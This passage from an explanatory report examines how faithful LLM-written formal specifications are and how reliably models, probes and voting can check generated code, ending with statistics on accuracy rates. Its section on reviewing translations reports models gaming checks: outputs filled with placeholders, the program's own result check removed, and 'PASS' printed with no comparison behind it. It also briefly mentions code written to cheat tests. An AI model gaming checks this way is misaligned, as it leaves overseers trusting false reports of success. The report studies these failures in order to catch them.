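Experts can miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes a generated specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

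### Too weak, too strong, wrong or silent

Suppose the pump's software has to list its log entries in order of time. A specification for this could be unfaithful in four ways:

| Fault | What the specification requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The list is in order of time | An empty list passes |
| Too strong | The list is complete, and each entry is later than the one before | No program can comply if two entries have the same time |
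| Wrong | The list is complete, with the newest entry first | A correct program fails and a backwards one passes |
| Silent on a case | The list is complete and in order of time | Entries with the same time can appear in either order |

If an alarm and a rate change happened in the same second, an investigator might need to know which came first. The request for a list "in order of time" doesn't settle how to order these two events, so comparing the specification with the request wouldn't reveal a gap. Somebody has to notice the case and decide. A specification that is too weak is easier to fix, because the request already contains what is missing.

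Preconditions, by contrast, make a proof easier when they demand too much of the inputs. If the contract for `safe_rate` required a dose below 1,000 micrograms per hour, the converted rate could never reach the limit. An engineer could then delete the limit check and the proof would still succeed, but it would no longer cover the large orders that the limit is meant to stop.

### Comparing a specification with a reference

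Researchers can't compare a specification directly with what somebody had in mind, so they compare it with a substitute. *CLEVER* (2025), a set of 161 small programming problems, uses a reference specification written by a person. The model first writes its own specification in Lean without seeing the reference. It then receives the reference and must prove the two equivalent, meaning that both accept the same outputs for every input. Finally, it writes the program and proves that it satisfies the reference. In the original tests, no method completed all these steps for more than one problem.

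*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the exercise with three newer agents, the best of which completed 59 problems. The agents kept reporting that the references were wrong. The researchers found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every one. *VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, had noted that this kind of scoring assumes the reference is sound and complete.

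The equivalence test can reject a good specification even when the reference is sound. In 13 further problems, the description allowed a different but defensible reading, which the test counted as a failure. The test can also pass a useless specification, because two specifications that each contradict themselves accept no output and are therefore equivalent.

Proving that two specifications are equivalent is also hard. Yang and colleagues had 29 problems with one usable specification from a person and one from a model, but they could prove only nine of the pairs equivalent. For three more pairs, they could prove only one direction of the equivalence, but concluded from reading the specifications that they meant the same thing.

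### Trying out wrong answers

Another approach is to check whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Yang and colleagues did this for 164 problems. For each problem they used an average of 756 correct outputs, and ten wrong ones produced by running altered programs. A model then tried to prove, in Rocq, that the specification accepted each output. A specification passed if the model could prove this for all the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones. Across six models from 2025 and earlier, between 1% and 28% of the specifications passed.

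These scores are a poor measure of faithfulness. Specifications written by experts passed only 30% of the time, because the model often failed to prove that a good specification accepted a correct output. Many of the generated specifications didn't compile. Testing on wrong outputs didn't change the scores, because every specification that passed on the correct outputs also passed on the wrong ones. This may be because the problems were simple. Passing on a wrong output is also weak evidence, because failing to prove that a specification accepts the output doesn't show that the specification rejects it.

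### Checking each obligation

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, measured how much of the request a specification covers. They wrote 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, and listed the obligations that each request contained. The model never saw these lists. It wrote a specification, then wrote code to match it, and could not change the specification afterwards. For a problem with *M* obligations, the score is:

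coverage = (1/*M*) × (number of obligations that the specification covers)

A specification covers an obligation about the result if it logically implies that obligation. A solver checks this. For a precondition, the implication must hold in the opposite direction, so a model gets no credit for ruling out valid inputs. In one problem, a function had to return *x* if a flag was true and *y* if it was false. The generated specification mentioned only the true case, so its coverage was one half. Code could have returned any value in the false case and still satisfied it.

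The study scored the code separately, by whether it verified against the model's own specification. It then counted the problems in which the code verified and the specification covered every obligation. These are averages over four models and four languages:

| Method | Code verified | Average coverage | Verified with full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, then code | 71% | 72% | 44% |
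| With repair of the code | 80% | 72% | 47% |
| Obligations listed first | 66% | 78% | 46% |
| Obligations listed first, with repair | 76% | 78% | 49% |

With the simplest method, more than a third of the verified programs had a specification that missed at least one obligation. Repairing the code raised the share of programs that verified by nine percentage points. The share that verified and also had a specification covering every obligation rose by only three, because repair can't add an obligation missing from the specification. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, reached 65.5% on this combined measure.

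Having the model list the obligations first gave fuller specifications but fewer verified programs. One C function had to add the number stored at one memory address to the number stored at another. Its first specification covered only the sum, and the code passed verification. The fuller one also required the number being added to stay unchanged, which the verifier couldn't prove. The failed proof pointed to a real gap that the first specification didn't cover. The code did nothing to ensure that the two addresses were different, and if they were the same, changing one number would change the other.

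The coverage score depends on the researchers' own lists. When a request left a detail open, the researchers used their reference specification to settle it, so a model could lose credit for a reasonable choice. A specification can also get full coverage and still demand too much.

### Specifications that copy the code's mistakes

A model that writes a specification for existing code can copy the code's faults into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this with 1,403 small C programs written by people for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 were incorrect. Three models received each task and program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL. Frama-C then tried to verify the program against that specification. If the program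 is incorrect, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

| Model | Faithful specifications for the 903 incorrect programs | Passed because the specification copied the fault | Passed because the specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 222 (24.6%) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 219 (24.3%) | 36 | 33 |

The models wrote 185 specifications that let an incorrect program pass, and 60% of those had copied the program's fault. Their specifications for the correct programs led to 277 successful proofs, so 40% of all 462 successful proofs were for incorrect programs. That share partly reflects the mix of programs, but it would still be about 27% with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.

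One of the correct programs used the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a diamond shape that grows by one ring at a time. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and the proof succeeded at once. When it was also given the task, it defined the count ring by ring, and the prover couldn't show that this definition agreed with the formula. A postcondition copied from the code would have been just as easy to prove if the formula had been wrong.

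Most of the other specifications for incorrect programs were invalid ACSL, misstated the task or were too complex for the researchers to classify. GPT-5.5 had 303 unclassified specifications, so its true share of faithful ones may be higher. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. On the other hand, contest problems are described in more detail than most industrial requests, which should make them easier to specify.

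Feedback from the verifier didn't reliably help. Over several rounds of repair, two of the models wrote more faithful specifications for the incorrect programs. GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse, possibly because further changes brought the specification closer to the faulty code.

### Requests that leave things out

Many faults in generated code arise because the request leaves out details. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, examined about 200 faults each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They judged that a reader could recognise more than 80% of them from a plain-English description of what the code did. Of these recognisable faults, 44% to 47% came from details missing from the request. For example, a model might discard records that the user wanted to keep, or return a default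 value where the user expected an error message.

Some missing details are the same for every request in a field, so a team can write them down once. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, tested a 267-word "specification frame" of this kind for business software. Its rules included storing money in exact decimal form, because ordinary computer fractions can't represent ten cents exactly, and not charging a customer twice when a payment request is repeated. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, in a plan that also ruled out replacing any output after seeing it. Dhuri then gave 50 tasks to five models, once with the frame and once without. The tasks never mentioned the rules.

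The frame reduced defects for all five models, by an average of 0.16 to 0.70 per task, and helped most with the models that made the most mistakes without it. When the two versions of a program differed, the one with the frame had fewer defects 95% of the time. Bandit, a security scanner unconnected with the frame, found 53 problems of medium or high severity in the programs without the frame and 11 in those with it.

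Dhuri worked alone, wrote both the frame and the tasks, and chose tasks to which the frame's rules applied. The effect may therefore be smaller on everyday work, though the scanner's results make it unlikely that the scoring created the whole difference. A fixed frame also can't supply details specific to one product. For a pump, it could require every alarm to have a deadline, but an engineer would still have to set the deadline.

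### Requests that are wrong

The frame worked because models tended to follow its rules, but the same tendency does harm when an instruction is mistaken. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 faulty Python programs to repair. Each model tried every program three times, once with a correct diagnosis of the fault, once with a plausible diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the code, and once with no diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis gave the worst results, and for the three open-weight models it was worse than no diagnosis.

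When asked separately, the same models usually said the wrong diagnosis was incorrect, but they still produced more errors when told to act on it. In a further experiment, the researchers took programs that a wrong diagnosis had made worse and gave the model up to five more wrong diagnoses. The model then had five attempts to repair the result using its own judgement and the failing tests, but most of these programs never became better than the faulty original.

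The models ran with little or no extended reasoning. The last experiment used only programs that had already been damaged, so it shows that the harm can persist but not how often it would occur in ordinary work. Still, a model that can spot a bad instruction when asked may not object to one while writing code.

Following a mistaken instruction can raise the instruction delivery rate while making the software worse. Suppose an engineer mistakenly writes the first pump instruction as "multiply the ordered dose by the concentration". A model that follows all five instructions scores 100%, but its program could deliver a drug 25 times too fast, as in the earlier example. A model that divides instead, as the units require, and follows the other four instructions scores 80%. Stopping to report the mistake would be the most useful response, but it would leave no program to score. Someone who knows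 the subject therefore has to check the instructions before anyone counts how many the code follows.

### Who confirms the meaning?

One remedy is to have the user check specific examples. Lahiri describes a tool, TiCoder, that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their results differ, and prompts the user to say which result is right. For a function that finds the elements two lists share, the question might be whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who answers "no" makes clear that the result shouldn't contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of generated code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. However, the user confirms the meaning only for the examples that the tool selects. If all the candidate programs are based on the same wrong assumption, their results won't differ in a way that exposes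 it.

Yuan and colleagues' method, *verifiable literate programming*, asks people about the program itself. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes the code, and mostly fixed rules translate it into structured English.
2. A model links each part of the request to the matching lines of the description and flags likely mismatches.
3. The user answers a question about each flagged line, and a model corrects the code.
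4. Automated tools check the corrected code against the properties that the user has approved.

For the pump routine with the late alarm, the description would include a line such as "if blocked_count is at least 10, sound the alarm". The method could link this line to "within five seconds of a blockage" and include a question about whether ten readings is right, which an engineer who couldn't read Python could answer.

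In tests on 1,140 general programming tasks and 30 based on finance papers, the share of correct programs ranged from 28.7% to 73.2% without the method and from 65.4% to 93.5% with it, depending on the model and benchmark. The method also beat TiCoder and two other methods that involve the user. However, a language model played the user in these tests and could consult the correct program. Real users have no such reference, and may not have thought about the case in question. Yuan and colleagues also had eight people each use the method on two tasks. The results fell within the range of the simulated ones, but sixteen sessions are too few for a precise estimate.

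The users also don't read every line. With GPT-5.4, the method generated roughly nine questions per general task and 86 per finance task, and 55% to 66% of them led to a change in the code. Users can still miss a mismatch that the model fails to flag. An omission is even harder to catch if neither the request nor the code mentions what is missing. For example, the method would have nothing to flag in the pump routine that keeps pushing against a blocked tube.

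A third remedy is to write several specifications independently and compare them. This is good at exposing ambiguity, as Hall and Eiers found with the dialysis requirements. It can also expose mistakes. Comparing generated specifications with CLEVER's references made half of the references look wrong. When two versions disagree, a solver can often produce an input on which they differ, and a person can decide what should happen.

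It is harder to learn anything from agreement, because two versions by the same model may share a misreading or omit the same case. Producing more versions doesn't ensure that one of them is right, either. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of the problems on which an earlier attempt had not matched the reference. Of these problems, 24 had a sound reference, and one of Claude's candidates matched it in only nine.

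All of these methods still require a person who knows what the software is for. Agents found the errors in CLEVER's 80 disputed references and wrote out the arguments, but CLEVER's creators still had to judge each reference.

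## How well can language models check code?

Language models already do much of the checking that people have no time for, as GPT-5.2 did in Harness-IF. A model can help check code in four main ways. It can read the request and the code and judge whether they match, or report how confident it is in code it wrote. It can also write several programs for the same request, for a tool to compare what they do. Researchers can also look for signs of correctness in the numbers the model computes internally.

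### Two kinds of mistake

A checker's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong programs it accepts, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct programs it rejects. Correcting a measured accuracy rate for the checker's mistakes requires both rates.

The share of accepted code that is wrong depends on both of the judge's error rates and on how much of the code was wrong to begin with. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong programs and rejects 30% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 programs are wrong, the judge accepts 630 correct programs and 5 wrong ones, so 0.8% of the accepted code is wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 are wrong, it accepts 350 correct programs and 25 wrong ones, so 6.7% of the accepted code is wrong.

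### A judge that reads the code

The simplest method is to give a model the request and the code and ask whether the code satisfies the request. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models this way on more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models couldn't run the code. The results below are from when they had to answer only yes or no, on two of the three task sets: HumanEval (short Python functions) and MBPP (beginners' problems).

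| Judge | HumanEval: wrong code accepted | HumanEval: correct code rejected | MBPP: wrong code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% | 26.2% | 6.6% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 3.7% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 10.3% | 34.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 35.9% | 5.3% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 3.6% | 74.7% |

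The judges rejected far more correct code than they accepted wrong code. The third set, QuixBugs, contains faulty versions of well-known algorithms. Some judges had a higher false acceptance rate on this set, reaching 40% for Mistral Small.

Some judge models became stricter but no more accurate when asked to explain their verdicts. When GPT-4o also had to give a reason, the number of wrong programs it accepted on MBPP fell from 19 to zero, but the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 36% to 74%. When it also had to propose a fix, that share reached 88%. A team that can't tolerate a missed fault might accept more false alarms, but engineers who keep receiving them may start to ignore the warnings.

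Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 of these mistaken rejections. In 48%, the judge's stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the reason was a requirement that was not in the task. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the judge's suggested fix against tests, so that a complaint must be backed by a difference in behaviour.

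The low false acceptance rates may partly reflect the kind of fault, since many of the faulty programs were correct ones with a defect planted in them. *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) used programs that models had themselves got wrong. Four open models each wrote C functions for 89 simple tasks, and tests showed that 155 of the 356 functions were wrong. Each model then judged all of them.

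Llama 3 70B had written 31 wrong functions, and the published rates imply that it accepted about 24 of them (77%) as correct. The study found no pattern of models favouring their own code, so favouritism doesn't explain this. Llama 3 70B's verdicts on its own functions were right 65% of the time, the same score it would have got by answering yes every time. Gemma 7B answered yes to almost everything, and Llama 3 8B answered no to almost everything. A model can therefore look moderately useful when measured by accuracy, even if it isn't checking the code.

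The same models did better when given evidence. Dolcetti and colleagues showed each model the faulty functions together with a failed test, and allowed up to six attempts at a repair. Llama 3 70B got 92 of the 155 functions to pass. The study scored the repairs with the same tests the model had seen, so some repaired functions may still be wrong on other inputs.

All of these judges are old by December 2026 standards, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer caught almost every cheat. But code written to fit a faulty test is easier to spot than an honest mistake such as the pump's late alarm, which looks like a sensible filter for pressure spikes.

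### A second check on code that had passed

A judge can also examine code that has already passed another check. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) had three models translate scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing code that does many calculations at once. They used two translation systems and obtained 999 results. An automatic check accepted the 70.1% that compiled, ended normally and didn't print the word "FAIL".

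DeepSeek V4 Flash then reviewed the results, with access to the original program and the output of the translated one. Its instructions were stricter. It had to reject translations that skipped the real work, and it couldn't accept a printed "PASS" without supporting evidence. The pass rate fell to 58.4%. The review had overturned 117 passes, about one in six:

| Main reason for rejection | Translations |
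|---|---|
| Placeholder instead of the real calculation | 31 |
| Numerical error | 28 |
| Program's own check of its results removed or skipped | 25 |
| Wrong parameter | 12 |
| Indexing or memory error | 9 |
| Other | 12 |

One translated program filled its output with zeros. Another printed "PASS" even though the code that compared its results with a reference was gone. The automatic check could not catch either failure because it relied on programs to report their own failures.

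The true number of bad translations could be higher or lower than 117. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also one of the three translating models, and Shen and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts. Given how often Jin and Chen's judges rejected correct code, some of the 117 may have been good translations. The review never reversed a failure, but its instructions required it to treat any explicit sign of failure as final, so the lack of reversals is weak evidence that the failures were correct.

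### How human reviewers compare

People also make many mistakes when judging code. Without TiCoder's help, developers judged only 40% of generated code correctly. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already accepted, though this measures disagreement between reviewers rather than their error rate, since some of the rejections may have been right and the original approvals wrong. These are the closest figures for people, but they come from different tasks, so we can't use them to tell whether people or models review code better.

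### The model's own confidence

A model's confidence would be an easily obtained warning sign if it were low when the code was wrong. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 90% of the programs given 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration alone isn't enough to identify the incorrect programs. If 70% of a model's programs are correct and its confidence is 70% for every one, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

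*Token-level confidence* comes from the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. For a program of *n* tokens, a common score is the average of their logarithms:

score = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token *i*. Dividing by *n* keeps long programs from scoring worse just because they are long. *Stated confidence* is the level the model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence, for instance on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

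A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can both be high for wrong code. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) gives the example of a task to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. One program looked at the odd positions instead. CodeLlama 7B gave that program a higher probability than a correct one, and its stated confidence didn't rank the correct program first either. Token probabilities measure how typical a piece of code is, so a common mistake can get a high probability.

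Confidence scores also need to be tested against outcomes before anyone relies on them. In Shen and colleagues' study, the reviewing model gave each verdict a confidence score between 0 and 1, with a median of 0.95. Shen and colleagues call these scores calibrated because the model followed written rules, such as giving at least 0.95 when the output contained explicit proof of success. But calibrated scores match how often the verdicts are right, and the researchers report no such comparison.

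### Disagreement between programs

If a model writes two programs for the same request and they give different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreements to measure error without a reference solution. Valentin and colleagues run the sampled programs and compare the results, whereas an earlier method, HonestCoder (2024), compared the programs' structure.

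Let *e* be the chance that a newly generated program gives the wrong output on a random input, and *d* the chance that two such programs give different outputs. The programs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most *e* + *e*. Therefore:

*d* ≤ 2*e*, or equivalently *e* ≥ *d*/2

If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's error rate on that task is at least 10%. Disagreement sets a minimum for the error rate but no maximum. If every program makes the same mistake, the disagreement rate *d* is zero, and the error rate *e* could be as high as 100%. For example, if every program wrongly waits for ten readings before sounding the pump's alarm, comparing the programs would show no disagreement about the timing.

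More testing doesn't remove this limit. Suppose someone repeatedly generates two new programs, runs both on a random input and compares the outputs. After 299 comparisons without a difference, they can say with 95% confidence that the programs disagree less than 1% of the time, because a higher rate would probably have shown up by then (0.99²⁹⁹ is about 5%). They still can't put an upper bound on the error rate.

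Valentin and colleagues tried the method on HumanEval and MBPP with 16 models from 2025 and earlier. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 inputs. On tasks where some output was wrong, the programs disagreed 66% of the time on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP. When the researchers found no disagreement, the average error rate fell from 11% to 5% on HumanEval and from 30% to 19% on MBPP.

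Generating more programs per task exposed more of the faulty tasks, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81%, since programs generated at a higher temperature are more likely to differ.

The guarantee assumes that every input has exactly one right output. But a request to "remove duplicates" can reasonably be read in two ways, so two programs could give different outputs without either being clearly wrong. The difference is still useful, because it means somebody should ask the user what they meant. When one program is wrong, the difference doesn't show which one, so a person or a test has to decide.

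### Looking inside the model

As a model reads code, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A *probe* is a simple formula that tries to read something from these numbers, in this case whether the code is correct. Ribeiro and Devanbu built one as follows:

1. They collected pairs of programs for the same task, one that passed its tests and one that failed.
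2. They gave the model each program with its task, and recorded the hidden state of the last token in every layer.
3. They subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other, and used a standard statistical method to find the main direction along which these differences varied.
4. They chose the layer whose direction best separated correct from incorrect programs on pairs kept aside for this purpose.
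5. They scored each new program by how far its hidden state lay along that direction.

The method uses a probe to read the model's internal response to the code instead of asking the model to assess it. In tests on four models, the probe identified correct programs better than either token-level or stated confidence. It could also pick the most promising of several programs without running any of them. On HumanEval, this raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.3% over the model's usual single attempt, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, an existing method that trains a separate model to rank code. On BigCodeBench, a harder set, the improvement was 51.1%, but choosing at random from the same programs gave a 32.5% improvement, so the probe accounts for only part of the gain.

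The probe ranks programs against each other, so the top-ranked one can still be wrong. Its training labels came from test results, so a faulty program that passed weak tests would have been labeled correct. The probe also needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies usually don't give to customers of their commercial models.

### Why three checkers may be little better than one

It is tempting to make up for unreliable checkers by using several. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of wrong programs, and a team accepts a program only if all three accept it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same wrong program is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But the checkers may find the same faults hard to see:

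| How the misses overlap | Wrong programs that all three accept |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| Half of each checker's misses are faults that none of them can see | 5.0% |
| All three miss exactly the same faults | 10% |

In the middle row, where half of the misses have a common cause, 5% of wrong programs get past every checker, however many the team adds. The other misses are independent and let through only about 0.01% more. In total, the team lets through about fifty times as much wrong code as it expected.

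Extra checkers also reject more correct code. Three judges that each reject 26% of correct programs would together reject about 59% of them if those mistakes were independent. When the judges' mistakes overlap, they reject fewer correct programs together but also catch fewer incorrect ones.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. This should make the system highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

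Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

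The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Most were more reliable than the students who wrote them had estimated. But the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. The students also gave strikingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts had been hardest.

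Some supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had described it inaccurately (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated it with AI agents in place of students, using the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

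On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they had failed independently. Changing the agent or the language didn't prevent these shared failures. Many programs, in all three languages, had the same geometry error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle.

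Ron and colleagues also had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting therefore helps, but the averages overstate the benefit for a typical program because one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures. Any two good programs can outvote it, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting can't help when two of the three programs have the same fault, because then the majority is wrong.

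Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They tested 12 models, most of them older, on 224 problems. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would share one failure on average by chance (6 × 5 / 30). About two-thirds of the pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain, and the overlap was greater on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows.

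Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. That is less than half the improvement voting would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting gave only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, so it is a poor substitute for using a different model.

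### Do judges share their errors too?

Judges share errors as well, at least when they compare answers to general questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They measured how far two judges' errors coincide with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is roughly:

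*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For ten judges based on small open models, ρ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Better judges had more errors in common. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, slightly more than in the middle row of the table above. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With independent errors, a majority vote of three judges that are each 92% accurate would be right 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 93% of the time, barely better than one judge. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

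Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found that accurate models' errors overlapped strongly, but frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with each other. Adding weaker open models to the group provided more independent information, but the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on the main set of questions, slightly less often than the three strong judges' vote.

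These judges compared answers, and the overlap could differ when they review code. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring it on a small set of examples with trusted answers. For the pump, an engineer could plant known faults in correct code, as in mutation testing, and record which ones each checker misses. If all three checkers miss the late alarm, a fourth of the same kind is unlikely to catch it, but a test that times the alarm would.

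## How precise is a measured accuracy rate?

Suppose a team asks a model for 100 pump routines and, after careful checking, finds that 95 are correct. The measured accuracy rate is 95%, but another 100 requests would probably give a slightly different figure. The margin of error depends on how many programs the team checked, how much those programs have in common and how often the checker makes mistakes.

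### What the rate describes

The 95% is an estimate of how often the model writes a correct program for requests like these. An engineer who installs one of the programs needs a different figure, that program's *probability of failure on demand*, which is the chance that it fails when it has to act. For the 95 correct programs that chance is zero, leaving aside hardware faults. Of the other five, one might sound its alarm late at every lasting blockage and another might mishandle a single rare dose, so possibly none of the 100 programs fails 5% of the time.

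An accuracy rate can be a poor guide to how often the programs fail. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had an accuracy rate of 22%, yet most of their faulty programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. A generator can also have a high accuracy rate and occasionally write a program that fails on almost every input.

The precision of an accuracy rate also depends on which requests it is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a team that will only ever need those 100 routines, but a team that plans to keep using the model needs to know its generalized accuracy. This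 is harder to estimate precisely because the 100 requests might have been unusually easy or hard.

### What "95% confidence" means

A *confidence interval* is a range computed from a sample. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times with new requests and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% is therefore the success rate of the method, but people often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate lies in the one interval they have. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that such a statement applies to a Bayesian credible interval, which also needs an assumption about how likely each rate was before anyone saw the results.

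A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests were sampled. It doesn't widen if the team picked easy requests or if the checker accepted wrong code.

### Three intervals for 95 out of 100

The best-known interval uses the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results tend to follow. With *p̂* as the measured rate and *n* as the number of programs, it is:

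*p̂* ± 1.96 √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n* )

The square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For 95 correct out of 100, it is 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 4.3 points, so the interval runs from 90.7% to 99.3%.

This formula works out the standard error as if the measured rate were the true one. The *Wilson interval* avoids that shortcut. For each possible true rate, it uses the standard error that the sample would have if that rate were correct, and keeps the rate if the measured 95% lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. If the true rate were 88.8%, for example, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and 95% would be just within reach. Solving for the two end points gives, with *z* = 1.96:

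( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

A computer calculates the *Clopper–Pearson interval* from exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. The lower end is the true rate at which a sample would contain 95 or more correct programs only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the true rate at which it would contain 95 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

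| Method | 95 correct out of 100 | 100 correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.7% to 99.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 88.8% to 97.8% | 96.3% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 88.7% to 98.4% | 96.4% to 100% |

In the last column, where there are no failures, the normal interval's standard error is zero, so the interval wrongly implies that the model will never make a mistake.

### No failures in 100

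When every program is correct, the useful question is how high the failure rate could still be. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance that 100 independent programs are all correct is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

Taking logarithms gives 100 × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* is about 3/100. The same approximation works for other sample sizes. After *n* successes and no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. In the previous section, the same reasoning gave a bound of 1% from 299 comparisons without a disagreement.

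This bound is one-sided because a failure rate that might be zero needs no lower limit. It is therefore slightly tighter than the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which allows a failure rate of up to 3.6% (96.4% correct). A single failure among the 100 programs would raise the bound from 2.95% to about 4.7%. With no failures, the bound falls roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size, so showing that failures are very rare takes a very large sample with no failures.

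### How often the intervals miss

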